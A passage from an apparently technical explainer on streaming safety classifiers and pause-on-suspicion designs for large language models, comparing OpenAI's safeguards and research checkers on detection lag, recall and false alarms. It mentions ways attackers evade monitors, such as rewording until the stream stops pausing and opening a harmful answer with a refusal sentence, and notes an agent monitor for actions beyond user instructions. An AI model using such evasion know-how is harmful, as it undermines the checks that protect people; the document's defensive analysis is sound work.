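A three-second pause may not delay the end of the answer. Suppose the alarm comes after 200 tokens, at the three-second mark. If the model keeps writing in the background, 240 tokens are waiting when the stream resumes at six seconds, and the answer still ends at 10.5 seconds. If the model pauses too, the answer ends at 13.5 seconds. OpenAI writes that it pauses "streaming to the user", which could describe either case.

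The reader may not run out of text either. With the example's speeds, a steady reader is three seconds behind the model after about 17 tokens, so a pause of up to three seconds after the first dozen or so words won't make an average reader wait. But someone watching the newest text will see it freeze. Chatbot users in Tan and colleagues' study didn't mind waiting nine seconds, though that wait came before the answer began. A stream that stops mid-sentence may look more like a fault.

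The main argument for this design is that a mistaken pause does little harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 breaks the policy and the system pauses 2 percent of answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it pauses 20, and at least 19 of those are harmless. Ending that many harmless answers would be intolerable, but a pause delays each one by only three seconds. The operator can therefore set the fast classifier to react to weak signals and use the closer check to clear the false alarms. The closer check is expensive, but the operator runs it on only one answer in 50.

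### How much the system catches

OpenAI measured recall, the share of violating material that the system flags, for the fast classifiers and the reasoner working together.

| Subject | Overall | Prompts | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The system missed about one test case in 19 in biology and one in five in cybersecurity. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by combining borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations its investigations team wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't turned up in real use. OpenAI employees and experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the examples. The system could catch a larger share of everyday violations, since many of those are presumably more blatant, but a smaller share when someone keeps adjusting a request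 until it gets through.

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it probably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If the two kinds of check failed independently, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.798) = 94.9 percent

of the cybersecurity cases. The actual figure is 80.6, less than one point above the result for generated text alone. So the conversations that get past one check mostly get past the other as well, and reading the prompt adds very little in cybersecurity. In biology it adds about five points.

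The combined figures also don't show where the misses happen. If a fast classifier catches 84 percent of violations and a reasoner confirms 95 percent of those, the system catches 79.8 percent. It catches the same share if the classifier catches 95 percent and the reasoner confirms 84 percent. In the first case, most of the missed answers stream without a pause. In the second, most of them pause and then resume, so the operator would gain more by improving the reasoner. The false-alarm rate isn't given either, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many harmless answers the system stops for every harmful one.

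OpenAI argues that it can tolerate individual misses because serious harm takes many steps, and says meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each violating answer had an independent 20.2 percent chance of slipping through, five in a row would do so about once in 3,000 attempts. But a trick that gets past the checkers once will often work again, so OpenAI focused on "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Outside testers still found weaknesses in the safeguards.

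### What changed with GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same pause in almost the same words. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later that month, have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, so presumably only Sol of the two has the pause.

Astra also has a new monitor that can pause it when there are signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions as an agent, for instance by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions as it works, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor steps in. Stream-first has the same weakness, though an action may be harder to reverse than a paragraph. After such a pause, users of some products can read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether it should continue. Users don't get that choice when an answer is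 paused over a suspected bioweapon.

GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the September model in November. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, compared versions of the model with different safeguards. The results give some idea of how much can depend on the outer checks. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Every version with the full production safeguards always refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused even without the classifiers. The comparison covers all the production safeguards at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pause.

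### Who does the waiting

An average delay of 0.06 seconds can be spread very unevenly across users. Suppose 4 percent of users work in biology or computer security, half of their answers pause, and nobody else's do. The overall pause rate is still 2 percent and the average delay is still 0.06 seconds, but these specialists wait an average of 1.5 extra seconds for every answer.

The real distribution is unpublished, but it probably leans the same way. The classifiers screen for dangerous biology and hacking, and the people who regularly ask about those subjects are mostly professionals. A virologist troubleshooting an experiment and a security engineer testing a patch both write prompts that resemble an attacker's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, long-running agent tasks and tasks with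 no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected the checks to cause more friction at Astra's launch than it ultimately intends.

Agents are especially likely to be paused because they call the model repeatedly. If each call has a 2 percent chance of pausing, a job of 100 calls has an 87 percent chance of at least one pause. Such a job pauses twice on average, which adds six seconds and hardly matters. For a security engineer whose calls pause half the time, the same job takes two and a half minutes longer, with no unread text to read during the pauses.

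Mistaken blocks are a bigger problem than the wait. If the closer check wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless calls it examines, and its errors are independent, an engineer whose job pauses 50 times has a 39 percent chance of losing at least one answer. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful" activity as those of earlier models. Some of the additional blocked activity must be legitimate work, since OpenAI warns of friction for harmless users, but the company doesn't estimate how much.

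A SecureBio test roughly measures the trade-off in biology. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99 to 95.3 percent. The test counts both the model's own refusals and blocks by the checkers, so the results can't be used to tell which caused the change.

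OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a check can make a response take longer, that the response continues if it is safe, and that a notice about an additional check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. This is worth explaining because users could easily feel accused if a response froze without explanation and a warning followed.

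A pause also gives attackers information. OpenAI let its outside testers see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each message, and found that this helped the testers look for weak points far more systematically. A visible pause gives every user a small part of that feedback. An attacker can reword a request until the stream no longer pauses, which shows that the fast classifier no longer flags it. An operator could disguise the signal by adding random pauses to harmless answers, but this would make innocent users wait.

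### Retrying and vetted access

In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI offers an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model. This helps someone who asked a simple question in words that happened to look suspicious, but it is less useful to a researcher who chose the strongest model because the problem was hard.

On its help page, OpenAI suggests narrowing the request. It advises security workers to focus on fixing or preventing a problem and to omit unnecessary exploit details, and biologists to omit unnecessary procedural detail. It adds that rewording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. Users can report a mistaken block with the thumbs-down button. If it keeps happening, they can write to support with the exact message, the model, the time and a redacted description of the task.

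OpenAI runs vetted access programmes for people who regularly need answers that look dangerous. The biology programme admits life-science organisations after checking the institution and its planned work. The cybersecurity programme also admits individuals who verify their identity, and they must turn on stronger account security to keep their access. Vetting relaxes some restrictions but doesn't remove the monitoring, so an approved researcher's answer may still be paused.

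OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for security work. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, and Daybreak Red provides models specially trained for tasks such as testing exploits. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports how often the models completed two kinds of work with and without Blue.

| Task | Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
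|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program that proves a flaw is exploitable | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Writing a program that proves a flaw is exploitable | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For a security professional without vetted access, the wait matters little because the work usually doesn't get done at all. The figures again combine the model's refusals with the checkers' blocks. They also show that vetting makes some difference for those who get in. But Astra's access began with a limited group of organisations, and an independent biologist with no institution doesn't seem to qualify for the biology programme.

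### Delaying everything a suspected user asks

An operator can also base the delay on who is asking. OpenAI does this in its API, where apps can tag each request with a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one end user without revealing their name. If OpenAI suspects that a user is violating its policies, it may hold back that user's streamed answers while it runs additional checks. An answer that passes starts streaming, but if it fails, the request ends and the user sees none of it. OpenAI describes this as an initial, lower-consequence measure and advises developers to show a loading spinner while users wait.

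OpenAI writes that the checks run before it returns "the full response", which suggests that it holds this one person's answers until they are complete and checked. In the worked example, the first words would then appear after 10.65 seconds with the ordinary checker, or after 13.5 seconds with a three-second one. The average-delay formula still applies if *p* is the share of answers that go to suspected users. If that share is 1 percent, a 10.15-second hold adds about 0.1 seconds to the average.

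Holding back a suspected user's answers until they are checked is much stricter than pausing on individual alarms, because the delay can affect every answer, including a recipe or help with spelling. But no part of an answer that fails the check reaches the user's device, and the system no longer depends on a fast classifier detecting the problem in time. Evidence about a person can also build up over several conversations, none of which looks alarming alone. This works against people such as toxicologists, whose questions over an ordinary week of work may look like a suspicious pattern.

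Delay is a milder penalty than the next one. When OpenAI has high confidence, it blocks the identifier from its models, and according to the page, it can't currently unblock an individual. A company that slows down a customer by mistake can stop. That makes delay a sensible response to weak evidence, especially as the person affected may never learn that anyone suspected them. They may just think the app is slow and complain to its developer.

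OpenAI applies these user-level restrictions to risky biological and chemical activity, but describes a different process for cybersecurity. When suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the relevant models. If the developer supplies identifiers, the cut-off can apply to one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. The restriction lasts seven days unless support lifts it earlier.

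For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the company also acts on individual requests, presumably because it can't look for patterns in stored conversations. A suspicious request may return an error, and if the answer is streamed, that error can arrive after some text has been sent. The developer then has to decide what to do with a partial answer on the screen, as under stream-first.

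For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, GPT-6 Astra itself also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the checkers consider more of the user's earlier activity. A refusal needs no pause, so these users may get a response sooner than suspected users whose text OpenAI holds back.

### Identity checks before streaming

OpenAI required organisations to verify their identity before they could stream GPT-5's answers. Developers found that unverified organisations could still request complete, unstreamed answers. The error message, quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, was "Your organization must be verified to stream this model." But one developer got the same error with streaming switched off, and another was still getting it almost 24 hours after verifying.

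The person who started the thread thought the rule made no sense, since a model should be either fully available or fully restricted. Others objected to the verification itself, which an outside company carries out using a photograph of the applicant. Several had already paid for API credits and pointed out that their banks had verified them. Some said they would use Google's or Anthropic's models instead. One asked whether OpenAI had ever publicly explained the requirement, and nobody in the thread could point to an explanation.

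The rule may be a safety measure. OpenAI can check the whole text of an answer before sending it in one piece, so it could hold back answers for unverified developers and allow streaming only for customers it can identify and ban. This is a guess, and the error message doesn't show whether OpenAI checks unstreamed answers before returning them. Whatever its purpose, the rule delays every answer in an unverified developer's app, while a pause on suspicion delays only those that look suspicious. At the worked example's speed, the app's users wait 10.5 seconds for a 600-word answer, even if they only asked for a packing list.

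## How well a checker can judge an unfinished answer

A full hold lets the checker read the whole answer before it decides. The faster methods, including OpenAI's pause on suspicion, need a checker that can recognise a violation while the model is still writing it. The checker's *detection lag*, *d*, is the number of tokens between the start of a violation and the flag. It depends on how much text the checker has to read to recognise the violation, so faster hardware doesn't shorten it.

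### How much text to hold back

Suppose the server always holds back the newest *b* tokens, like the rolling buffer for models that take back their own text. By the time the verdict arrives, the model has written *d* violating tokens plus those it added during the check, and the newest *b* are still on the server:

violating tokens released = max(0, d + g·k − b)

A 20-token buffer is therefore too small for a checker that needs 100 tokens of evidence. In the worked example, the model has written 112 violating tokens by the time the verdict arrives, and 92 of them have left the server. Even with an instant verdict, 80 would have left. Holding them all back requires a 112-token buffer, which delays the first word from 0.75 seconds to 1.9 seconds.

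Short chunks have the same weakness. With 20-token chunks, this checker detects the violation only in the fifth chunk, after the server has released the first four.

Measured lags can be much shorter than 100 tokens. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) tested three checkers on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. They set each checker's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of a separate set of harmless answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a checker from Alibaba's Qwen team, then caught 84.7 percent of the harmful answers with a median lag of 7 tokens. With the limit lowered to 1 percent, it caught 61 percent with a median lag of 17 tokens.

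The median presumably covers only the answers the checker caught. If so, a 17-token buffer with instant verdicts would have held back all the violating text in about 30 percent of the harmful answers at the stricter setting. Roughly another 30 percent would have leaked some text before the checker stopped them, and 39 percent would have streamed to the end. Some of the leaked tokens would have been harmless, though, because the count starts at the beginning of the marked sentence, which often opens with harmless words.

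### Why training on complete answers is not enough

Checkers trained on finished answers, each with a single label, treat an unfinished answer as if it were complete. *From Judgment to Interference* argues that this makes them stop harmful answers late, because they judge more accurately as they read more.

A checker can also raise false alarms partway through an answer. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a checker on the final verdict alone puts no constraint on its earlier verdicts. This does no harm if the operator uses only the final verdict, but in a live stream a single false alarm ends the answer.

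Researchers usually summarise both kinds of error in one score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A perfect checker scores 1, or 100 on the scale some papers use.

Li and colleagues trained a small checker only on labels for complete answers. On prompts from the public WildGuard collection, it scored 0.843 when only its last verdict on each answer counted, but 0.509 when any flag along the way counted, as in streaming. Their full method, which also trains the earlier verdicts, raised the streaming score to 0.833. The gap depends on the prompts: on another set, S-Eval, the checker trained only on complete answers did equally well either way.

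Yu and colleagues found a similar gap with SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence checker. When trained only on complete answers, it caught 54 percent of the harmful answers in the WildGuardTest test set by the end of the first sentence. Adding partial answers to the training raised this to 83 percent.

The team that built StreamSafe, a collection of responses in which the model's reasoning comes before the answer, used it to test existing checkers. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version of Qwen3Guard built for complete text, scored an F1 of 95.3 when it could read each response to the end. When it judged the response after every sentence, it flagged 45 percent of the safe responses at some point. Reasoning about a dangerous request may well sound dangerous until the model decides to refuse.

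A developer who trains a checker on partial answers must decide how to label them. If each one gets the label of the finished answer, even the opening word "The" is marked as harmful whenever the full answer is harmful. Labelling text as safe until the harm begins requires someone to find that point in many thousands of answers. The checkers below differ largely in how they handle this labelling problem.

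### Checkers that rule on every token

Anthropic tested its checkers against paid attackers and on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models generated training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. The output checker is a language model with an added component that scores the answer after every token. The score predicts whether the *complete* answer will be harmful, and the stream stops when the score passes a threshold.

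The training gives every partial answer the label of the finished one:

loss = λ × (text-prediction loss) + sum over all partial answers of the error in predicting the final label

The first term maintains the checker's ordinary language modelling ability, and λ sets that term's weight. Kavumba and colleagues object that the training method labels generic openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe. But the same openings also occur in safe answers, so with enough examples the checker learns how often answers that start this way turn out to be harmful. Its score for an opening is therefore a forecast that depends on the mix of safe and harmful answers in the training data.

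Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. That version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent without the checkers. It raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. The result against human attackers and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different systems, and Sharma and colleagues don't report either system's detection lag in their main results.

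One attacker seemed to have succeeded until Anthropic found that a fault in its own software had let through up to 128 tokens (about 96 words) after the checker flagged the output. That is more than most of the lags measured here.

Qwen3Guard-Stream uses labels that change partway through an answer. According to Lenin and colleagues, the Qwen team sampled possible continuations from every point in each unsafe answer and had Qwen3Guard-Gen score them. The team switched the label to unsafe at the first point from which most continuations were unsafe, provided another language model gave the same verdict. In use, the checker flags an answer only after two unsafe verdicts in a row.

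The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report (2025)* compares this checker with one that rereads the whole answer every 32 tokens. Rereading the 800-token answer in the worked example this way means processing 10,400 tokens instead of 800. The report also covers tests on responses that include the model's reasoning, which is informal and loosely structured. In those tests, the checker detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8 percent of cases. An operator who showed users the reasoning with a 128-token buffer could expect leaks in many of the other cases.

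The Streaming Content Monitor, the checker in *From Judgment to Interference*, also scores each token as it arrives. It has its own component for extracting features from the text, although some later papers group it with checkers that read the writing model's internal state. Its training data, FineHarm, contains 29,000 prompt-answer pairs with a label on every word. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. This method is crude, since even "kitchen" counts as harmful in a harmful sentence, but the researchers found it more reliable than asking a language model to pick out the harmful words.

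The monitor reached an F1 above 0.95, averaged over safe and harmful answers, after reading an average of 18 percent of each answer. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18 percent is roughly 100 tokens. That figure counts from the start of the answer rather than the start of the harm, so it isn't strictly a lag. But if the harm begins in the first sentence, a 20-token buffer would be far too small.

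### HaloGuard 2.0 and the prompt shortcut

HaloGuard 2.0, from Lenin and colleagues, gives the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. For a prompt *x* and answer tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, it computes after each token

pₜ = P(unsafe | x, r₁ … rₜ)

The checker stops the answer when pₜ, its harm score at token t, reaches 0.975, or when two scores in a row are at least 0.70. If the scores run 0.30, 0.72, 0.55, 0.74, 0.81, it stops at the fifth token. The higher threshold lets it catch a harmful answer only one token long, which a rule that always needs two high scores in a row would miss.

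The first version of the checker had learned to judge the question instead of the answer. In its training data, 98 percent of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so it could score well without reading further. Lenin and colleagues showed this with 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that stayed safe and one that turned harmful partway. The checker correctly flagged only the harmful answer in just 13.9 percent of the pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8 percent and neither in the rest. On the harmful answers, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began, which would score as excellent on a simple measure of lag.

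The team then trained a copy on 106,043 further answers, in which every safe answer had an unsafe counterpart and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. The released checker averages the weights of the original and the copy. On six public test sets with 12,347 answers, it flags 14.3 percent of the safe answers and misses 19.5 percent of the unsafe ones. Its average F1 is 83.6, compared with 81.0 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model and 83.57 for the best Qwen3Guard-Gen models, which read the whole answer before judging it.

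Averaging the two versions weakened the ability that the extra training was meant to improve. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone had a recall of 72.6 percent on answers that turn harmful midway, while the average had only 47.6 percent. The average did better on the public test sets, at 81.0 against 76.3. It is more likely to miss an answer about pesticides that turns into a recipe for poison, and a good F1 score doesn't show this.

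The headline speed of 0.37 milliseconds per token comes from dividing one step of 23.7 milliseconds among the 64 answers that the checker handles at once. Each answer gets a new verdict only every 23.7 milliseconds, or 42 times a second. The model in the worked example writes 80 tokens a second, so the checker would have to read two tokens per step to keep up. Lenin and colleagues expect better software to shorten the step, at least when the checker handles one answer at a time.

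### Waiting for a sentence

SentGuard checks an answer only at the end of each sentence. Yu and colleagues trained it on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, taking many of the partial ones from around the first unsafe sentence. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5 percent of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41 percent of safe ones at some point. The table shows the results on WildGuardTest, where the differences were large.

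| Checker | Caught by the end of sentence 1 | Caught by the end of sentence 2 | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 64.1% | 71.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 33.8% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 23.4% | 39.4% | 16.3% |

GPT-5.5's poor results suggest that general ability doesn't make up for a lack of training on partial text. A developer who asks a strong chatbot "is this safe so far?" may get more misses and more false alarms than with a small specialised checker.

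The sentence count starts at the beginning of the answer, so a checker that judged only the prompt would seem to detect harmful answers very quickly. SentGuard probably doesn't judge only the prompt, because it flags fewer than one in 20 safe answers in WildGuardTest, which contains many safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts. On another set, Safe-RLHF, it flags 15.2 percent of safe answers.

SentGuard holds each sentence in a buffer until it passes the check. The timing test used 10-token sentences, so if SentGuard catches a harmful answer in the second sentence, it has already released about 10 tokens, some or all of which may be harmless.

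### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, from Kavumba and colleagues, tries to flag an answer before it says anything harmful. Its score is the expected harm of the ways in which the answer could continue. To estimate this for a training example, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each and averaged a judge's scores:

target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) ÷ 16

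Suppose the text so far is "To build a bomb, first you must". If 12 of the 16 sampled continuations are harmful and score 1, and the other four are refusals and score 0, the target is the average, 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless. The sampling happens only in training, so the finished checker makes its forecast in a single step.

The researchers tested StreamGuard on the same 813 harmful answers that Zibakhsh and colleagues later used. They count an intervention as "on time" if the flag comes before the end of the marked sentence, because nobody had marked the exact word where the harm began. The last row of the table shows a version trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average. The false-alarm figures come from a different set, XSTest, whose harmless answers share many words with harmful ones.

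| Checker | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The lead of 2.7 points equals about 22 of the 813 answers. All of these answers are harmful, so a checker that flagged everything at the first token would score 100 percent. The scores are therefore meaningful only together with the false alarms. The marked sentence is the first one in 91 percent of cases, so the test provides little evidence about answers that go wrong later.

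A flag on the last token of a sentence counts as "on time" even if the user has already received the rest, which is about 26 tokens in a 20-word sentence. An operator who relies on the on-time figure would have to hold back at least a sentence.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses forecasting to cancel false alarms. The paper's example is "how to overdose", which a token-by-token checker may block at the last word even if the text goes on to discuss prevention. When the system's small checker model flags an answer, the same model, with an extra set of weights, summarizes how the answer will probably continue, reasons about it and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

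With GPT-4o as the writing model, FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.2 percent of answers to sensitive but harmless prompts, compared with 28.4 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, which it is based on. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 17.2 to 12.5 percent. False alarms dropped because of the second look, while the improvement against jailbreaks came from extra training of the first checker. Without the second look, slightly fewer jailbreak attempts would have succeeded (12.0 percent).

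OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 pauses the display during its closer check, but FreoStream keeps streaming during its second check. Wang and colleagues allow the second verdict up to 1,024 tokens and report only total running times, which were close to those of the original checker. In a test by Zibakhsh and colleagues, a model of the same size needed about 3 milliseconds per token. At that speed, the longest verdict would take about three seconds, during which the model in the worked example would release another 240 tokens. An operator could avoid this by pausing the stream during FreoStream's second check.

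### Reading the writing model's internal state

A checker that reads the writing model's internal state needs very little extra computation, so *k* is close to zero and almost all the remaining exposure comes from the lag.

Kelp keeps a small memory of how risky the answer has looked so far. Each new token updates the memory, strongly if the evidence is clear and weakly if it is ambiguous. Training pushes the scores for the first ten tokens of every answer towards "safe" and those for the last ten towards the answer's label, and it discourages the score from jumping around in between. No one has to mark where the harm begins. But the checker learns to treat the opening as safe even when an answer is harmful from the first word, which may delay detection by about ten tokens.

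Li and colleagues tested the checker Kelp on answers written by the models it was protecting, which most other tests don't do. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, so a 1,024-token answer took 23.1 seconds instead of 22.7. Its streaming F1 on the WildGuard prompts was 0.833, compared with 0.766 for the next-best checker, a small text classifier called RoBERTa. In a separate test, replacing flagged answers with a refusal reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5 to 2 percent. The main results don't separate misses from false alarms or measure the lag, so an operator can't use them to choose a buffer.

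*Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)*, the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system, tests an even simpler checker on Claude Sonnet 4. The checker computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity across all layers, using a window of 16 tokens. With every checker in the comparison set to refuse 0.1 percent of everyday conversations from WildChat, this one was almost as hard to fool as separate language models trained for the job. The researchers suggest using it as a first stage, with a more careful checker examining what it flags. OpenAI later described a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6.

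Zibakhsh and colleagues judged simple probes less favorably. They compared a separate checker, a probe on the model's internal state, and their own design, ToRA, which adds a small set of extra weights to the upper half of the writing model and shares the rest of its calculations.

| Design | Extra time per token | Harmful answers caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Median lag at 5% | Median lag at 1% |
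|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checker (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 86% | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| Probe (SingProbe) | 1.6% | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |
| Shared model (ToRA) | 3.5% | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 tokens | 8 tokens |

The separate checker seems to need a lot of computation here because it is as large as the writing model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the two share one graphics card. With a large commercial model, the same checker would add a far smaller proportion. The writing model's small size may also explain why the probe did poorly, since its internal state probably contains less useful information than Claude's. ToRA's short lag depends on training labels that mark where the harm begins. Without them, the lag rose to 25 tokens.

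Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, also use internal state, but that of a separate checker. They run Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which learned from complete answers, and look inside it as it reads. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks its internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers score each feature by how differently it behaves on safe and unsafe examples:

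score = (average on unsafe − average on safe) ÷ (spread on unsafe + spread on safe)

The alarm uses the 32 or so features with the highest scores and needs no further training. But the operator has to run an 8-billion-parameter model beside the chatbot, so *k* isn't close to zero, whereas for Kelp it is. The researchers don't report the added time in their main results.

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on answers from three test sets, compared with 77.0 for the next-best streaming checker. Nearly all of this lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. The two were level on Aegis 2.0, and NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on BeaverTails.

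Fang and colleagues also had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. NExT-Guard usually flagged an answer near that point, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to flag it earlier, apparently reacting to isolated keywords. Zibakhsh and colleagues instead measured a 7-token lag for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but the harm in their test nearly always began in the first sentence, which left the checker little room to flag it early.

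### How false alarms add up

A checker that rules many times on the same answer has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags harmless text with probability *f* at each check, and the *n* checks are independent, the probability that a harmless answer gets flagged at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the operator checks an 800-token answer in chunks of 100 tokens, and each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The eight checks would flag 0.8 percent of harmless answers. A checker that rules on every token makes 800 checks, so even with a false-alarm rate ten times lower, at 0.01 percent, it would flag 7.7 percent of harmless answers. To flag only 0.1 percent of them, it could raise a false alarm only about once in 800,000 checks.

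The checks aren't independent, because neighbouring verdicts rest on almost the same text. A checker that has accepted a nurse's question about overdose thresholds at token 300 will probably accept it at token 301. If all 800 verdicts agreed, the rate for the whole answer would be 0.01 percent, the same as for a single check. The true rate lies between that and 7.7 percent, so the operator has to measure it on complete answers. SentGuard's 7.41 percent and the 5 and 1 percent limits in Zibakhsh and colleagues' test are already rates for complete answers.

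Ignoring isolated flags can reduce false alarms. If false flags were independent at 0.01 percent per token, two in a row would occur in only about one harmless answer in 125,000. In practice, false flags tend to cluster, so the benefit is smaller. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, more than a third of the false alarms came within the first three tokens, when the checker was reacting to the prompt and would presumably have kept flagging.

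Requiring two flags in a row delays detection by only one token. Requiring more flags delays it further and can miss short answers entirely. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 needs three high scores in a row, so it can never flag an answer of one or two tokens, such as "Yes" to a question that should get a refusal. *From Judgment to Interference* proposes counting harmful tokens wherever they occur and stopping when the count reaches a number the operator chooses. A higher number gives fewer false alarms but lets more of the harmful text through.

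Averaging the scores has a similar effect. Suppose a checker stops the stream when the average of the last 16 scores reaches 0.5. A single false spike from 0 to 0.9 raises the average by less than 0.06, so the stream continues. If the scores jump from 0 to 0.9 when the harm begins and stay there, the average passes 0.5 at the ninth token. This is eight tokens later than without averaging, so the operator needs eight more tokens of buffer.

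During training, Sharma and colleagues set the checker's score at each point in an answer to the highest score so far. This matches streaming, where the system can't resume an answer it has already ended. It teaches the checker to raise its score only when it is confident, and they found that it improved results.

### Why test results may not match live traffic

About half of the answers in HaloGuard 2.0's six test sets are unsafe, and many of the safe ones were chosen because they look dangerous. If only one answer in 1,000 broke the rules and the checker kept its false-alarm rate of 14.3 percent, it would raise about 180 false alarms for every violation it caught. The false-alarm rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because most people ask about harmless things such as recipes and spreadsheets, but no one can work out from the test sets how much lower. Anthropic's 0.38 points on live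 traffic and the 0.1 percent setting on WildChat are better guides to what ordinary users would notice.

The labels in the test sets are also open to dispute. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their checker and judged the test's label wrong in 19.4 percent of them. In 18.1 percent, the test followed a different policy from theirs. They also used mistakes on the six test sets to design the extra training data, and chose the two thresholds on those sets. They kept the test answers out of the training data, and F1 barely fell when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other. Even so, the checker had more help with these tests than it would get with a new customer's traffic.

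A checker's results change when somebody else runs the test. Kelp came first in its own paper, but in Fang and colleagues' comparison its average F1 on answers was 73.2, the lowest of the five streaming checkers. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B caught 92 percent of the harmful answers in the Qwen team's own test set, but only 67 percent within six sentences on WildGuardTest.

Attackers change their methods, so a fixed test set can miss new attacks. People could get past an early version of HaloGuard by having the model begin a harmful answer with one sentence of refusal. The multilingual version misses 4.6 percent of harmful answers in English but 22.2 percent in Hindi.

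Several of these checkers also depend on Qwen3Guard models. Qwen3Guard supplied StreamGuard's training scores and ToRA's labels for where harm begins. FreoStream starts from Qwen3Guard-Stream, and NExT-Guard uses the internals of Qwen3Guard-Gen. If Qwen3Guard misses a kind of harm, the others may miss it too, so running two of them together may add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

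## How developers choose between delay and exposure

However good the checker is, the operator still has to decide whether keeping flagged text from a few users is worth making everyone wait. The operator can work this out with a short calculation, using rough estimates of how much harm the text would do and how bad a second of waiting is.

### Weighing harm against delay

Let *q* be the share of answers that break the policy and *s* the checker's recall. H(e) is the harm done when a user receives *e* tokens of violating text, and H(all) is the harm of a complete violating answer. A stream-first system exposes *e* tokens of each violation it catches and shows the missed ones in full, so the expected harm per answer is

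harm under stream-first = q × [s × H(e) + (1 − s) × H(all)]

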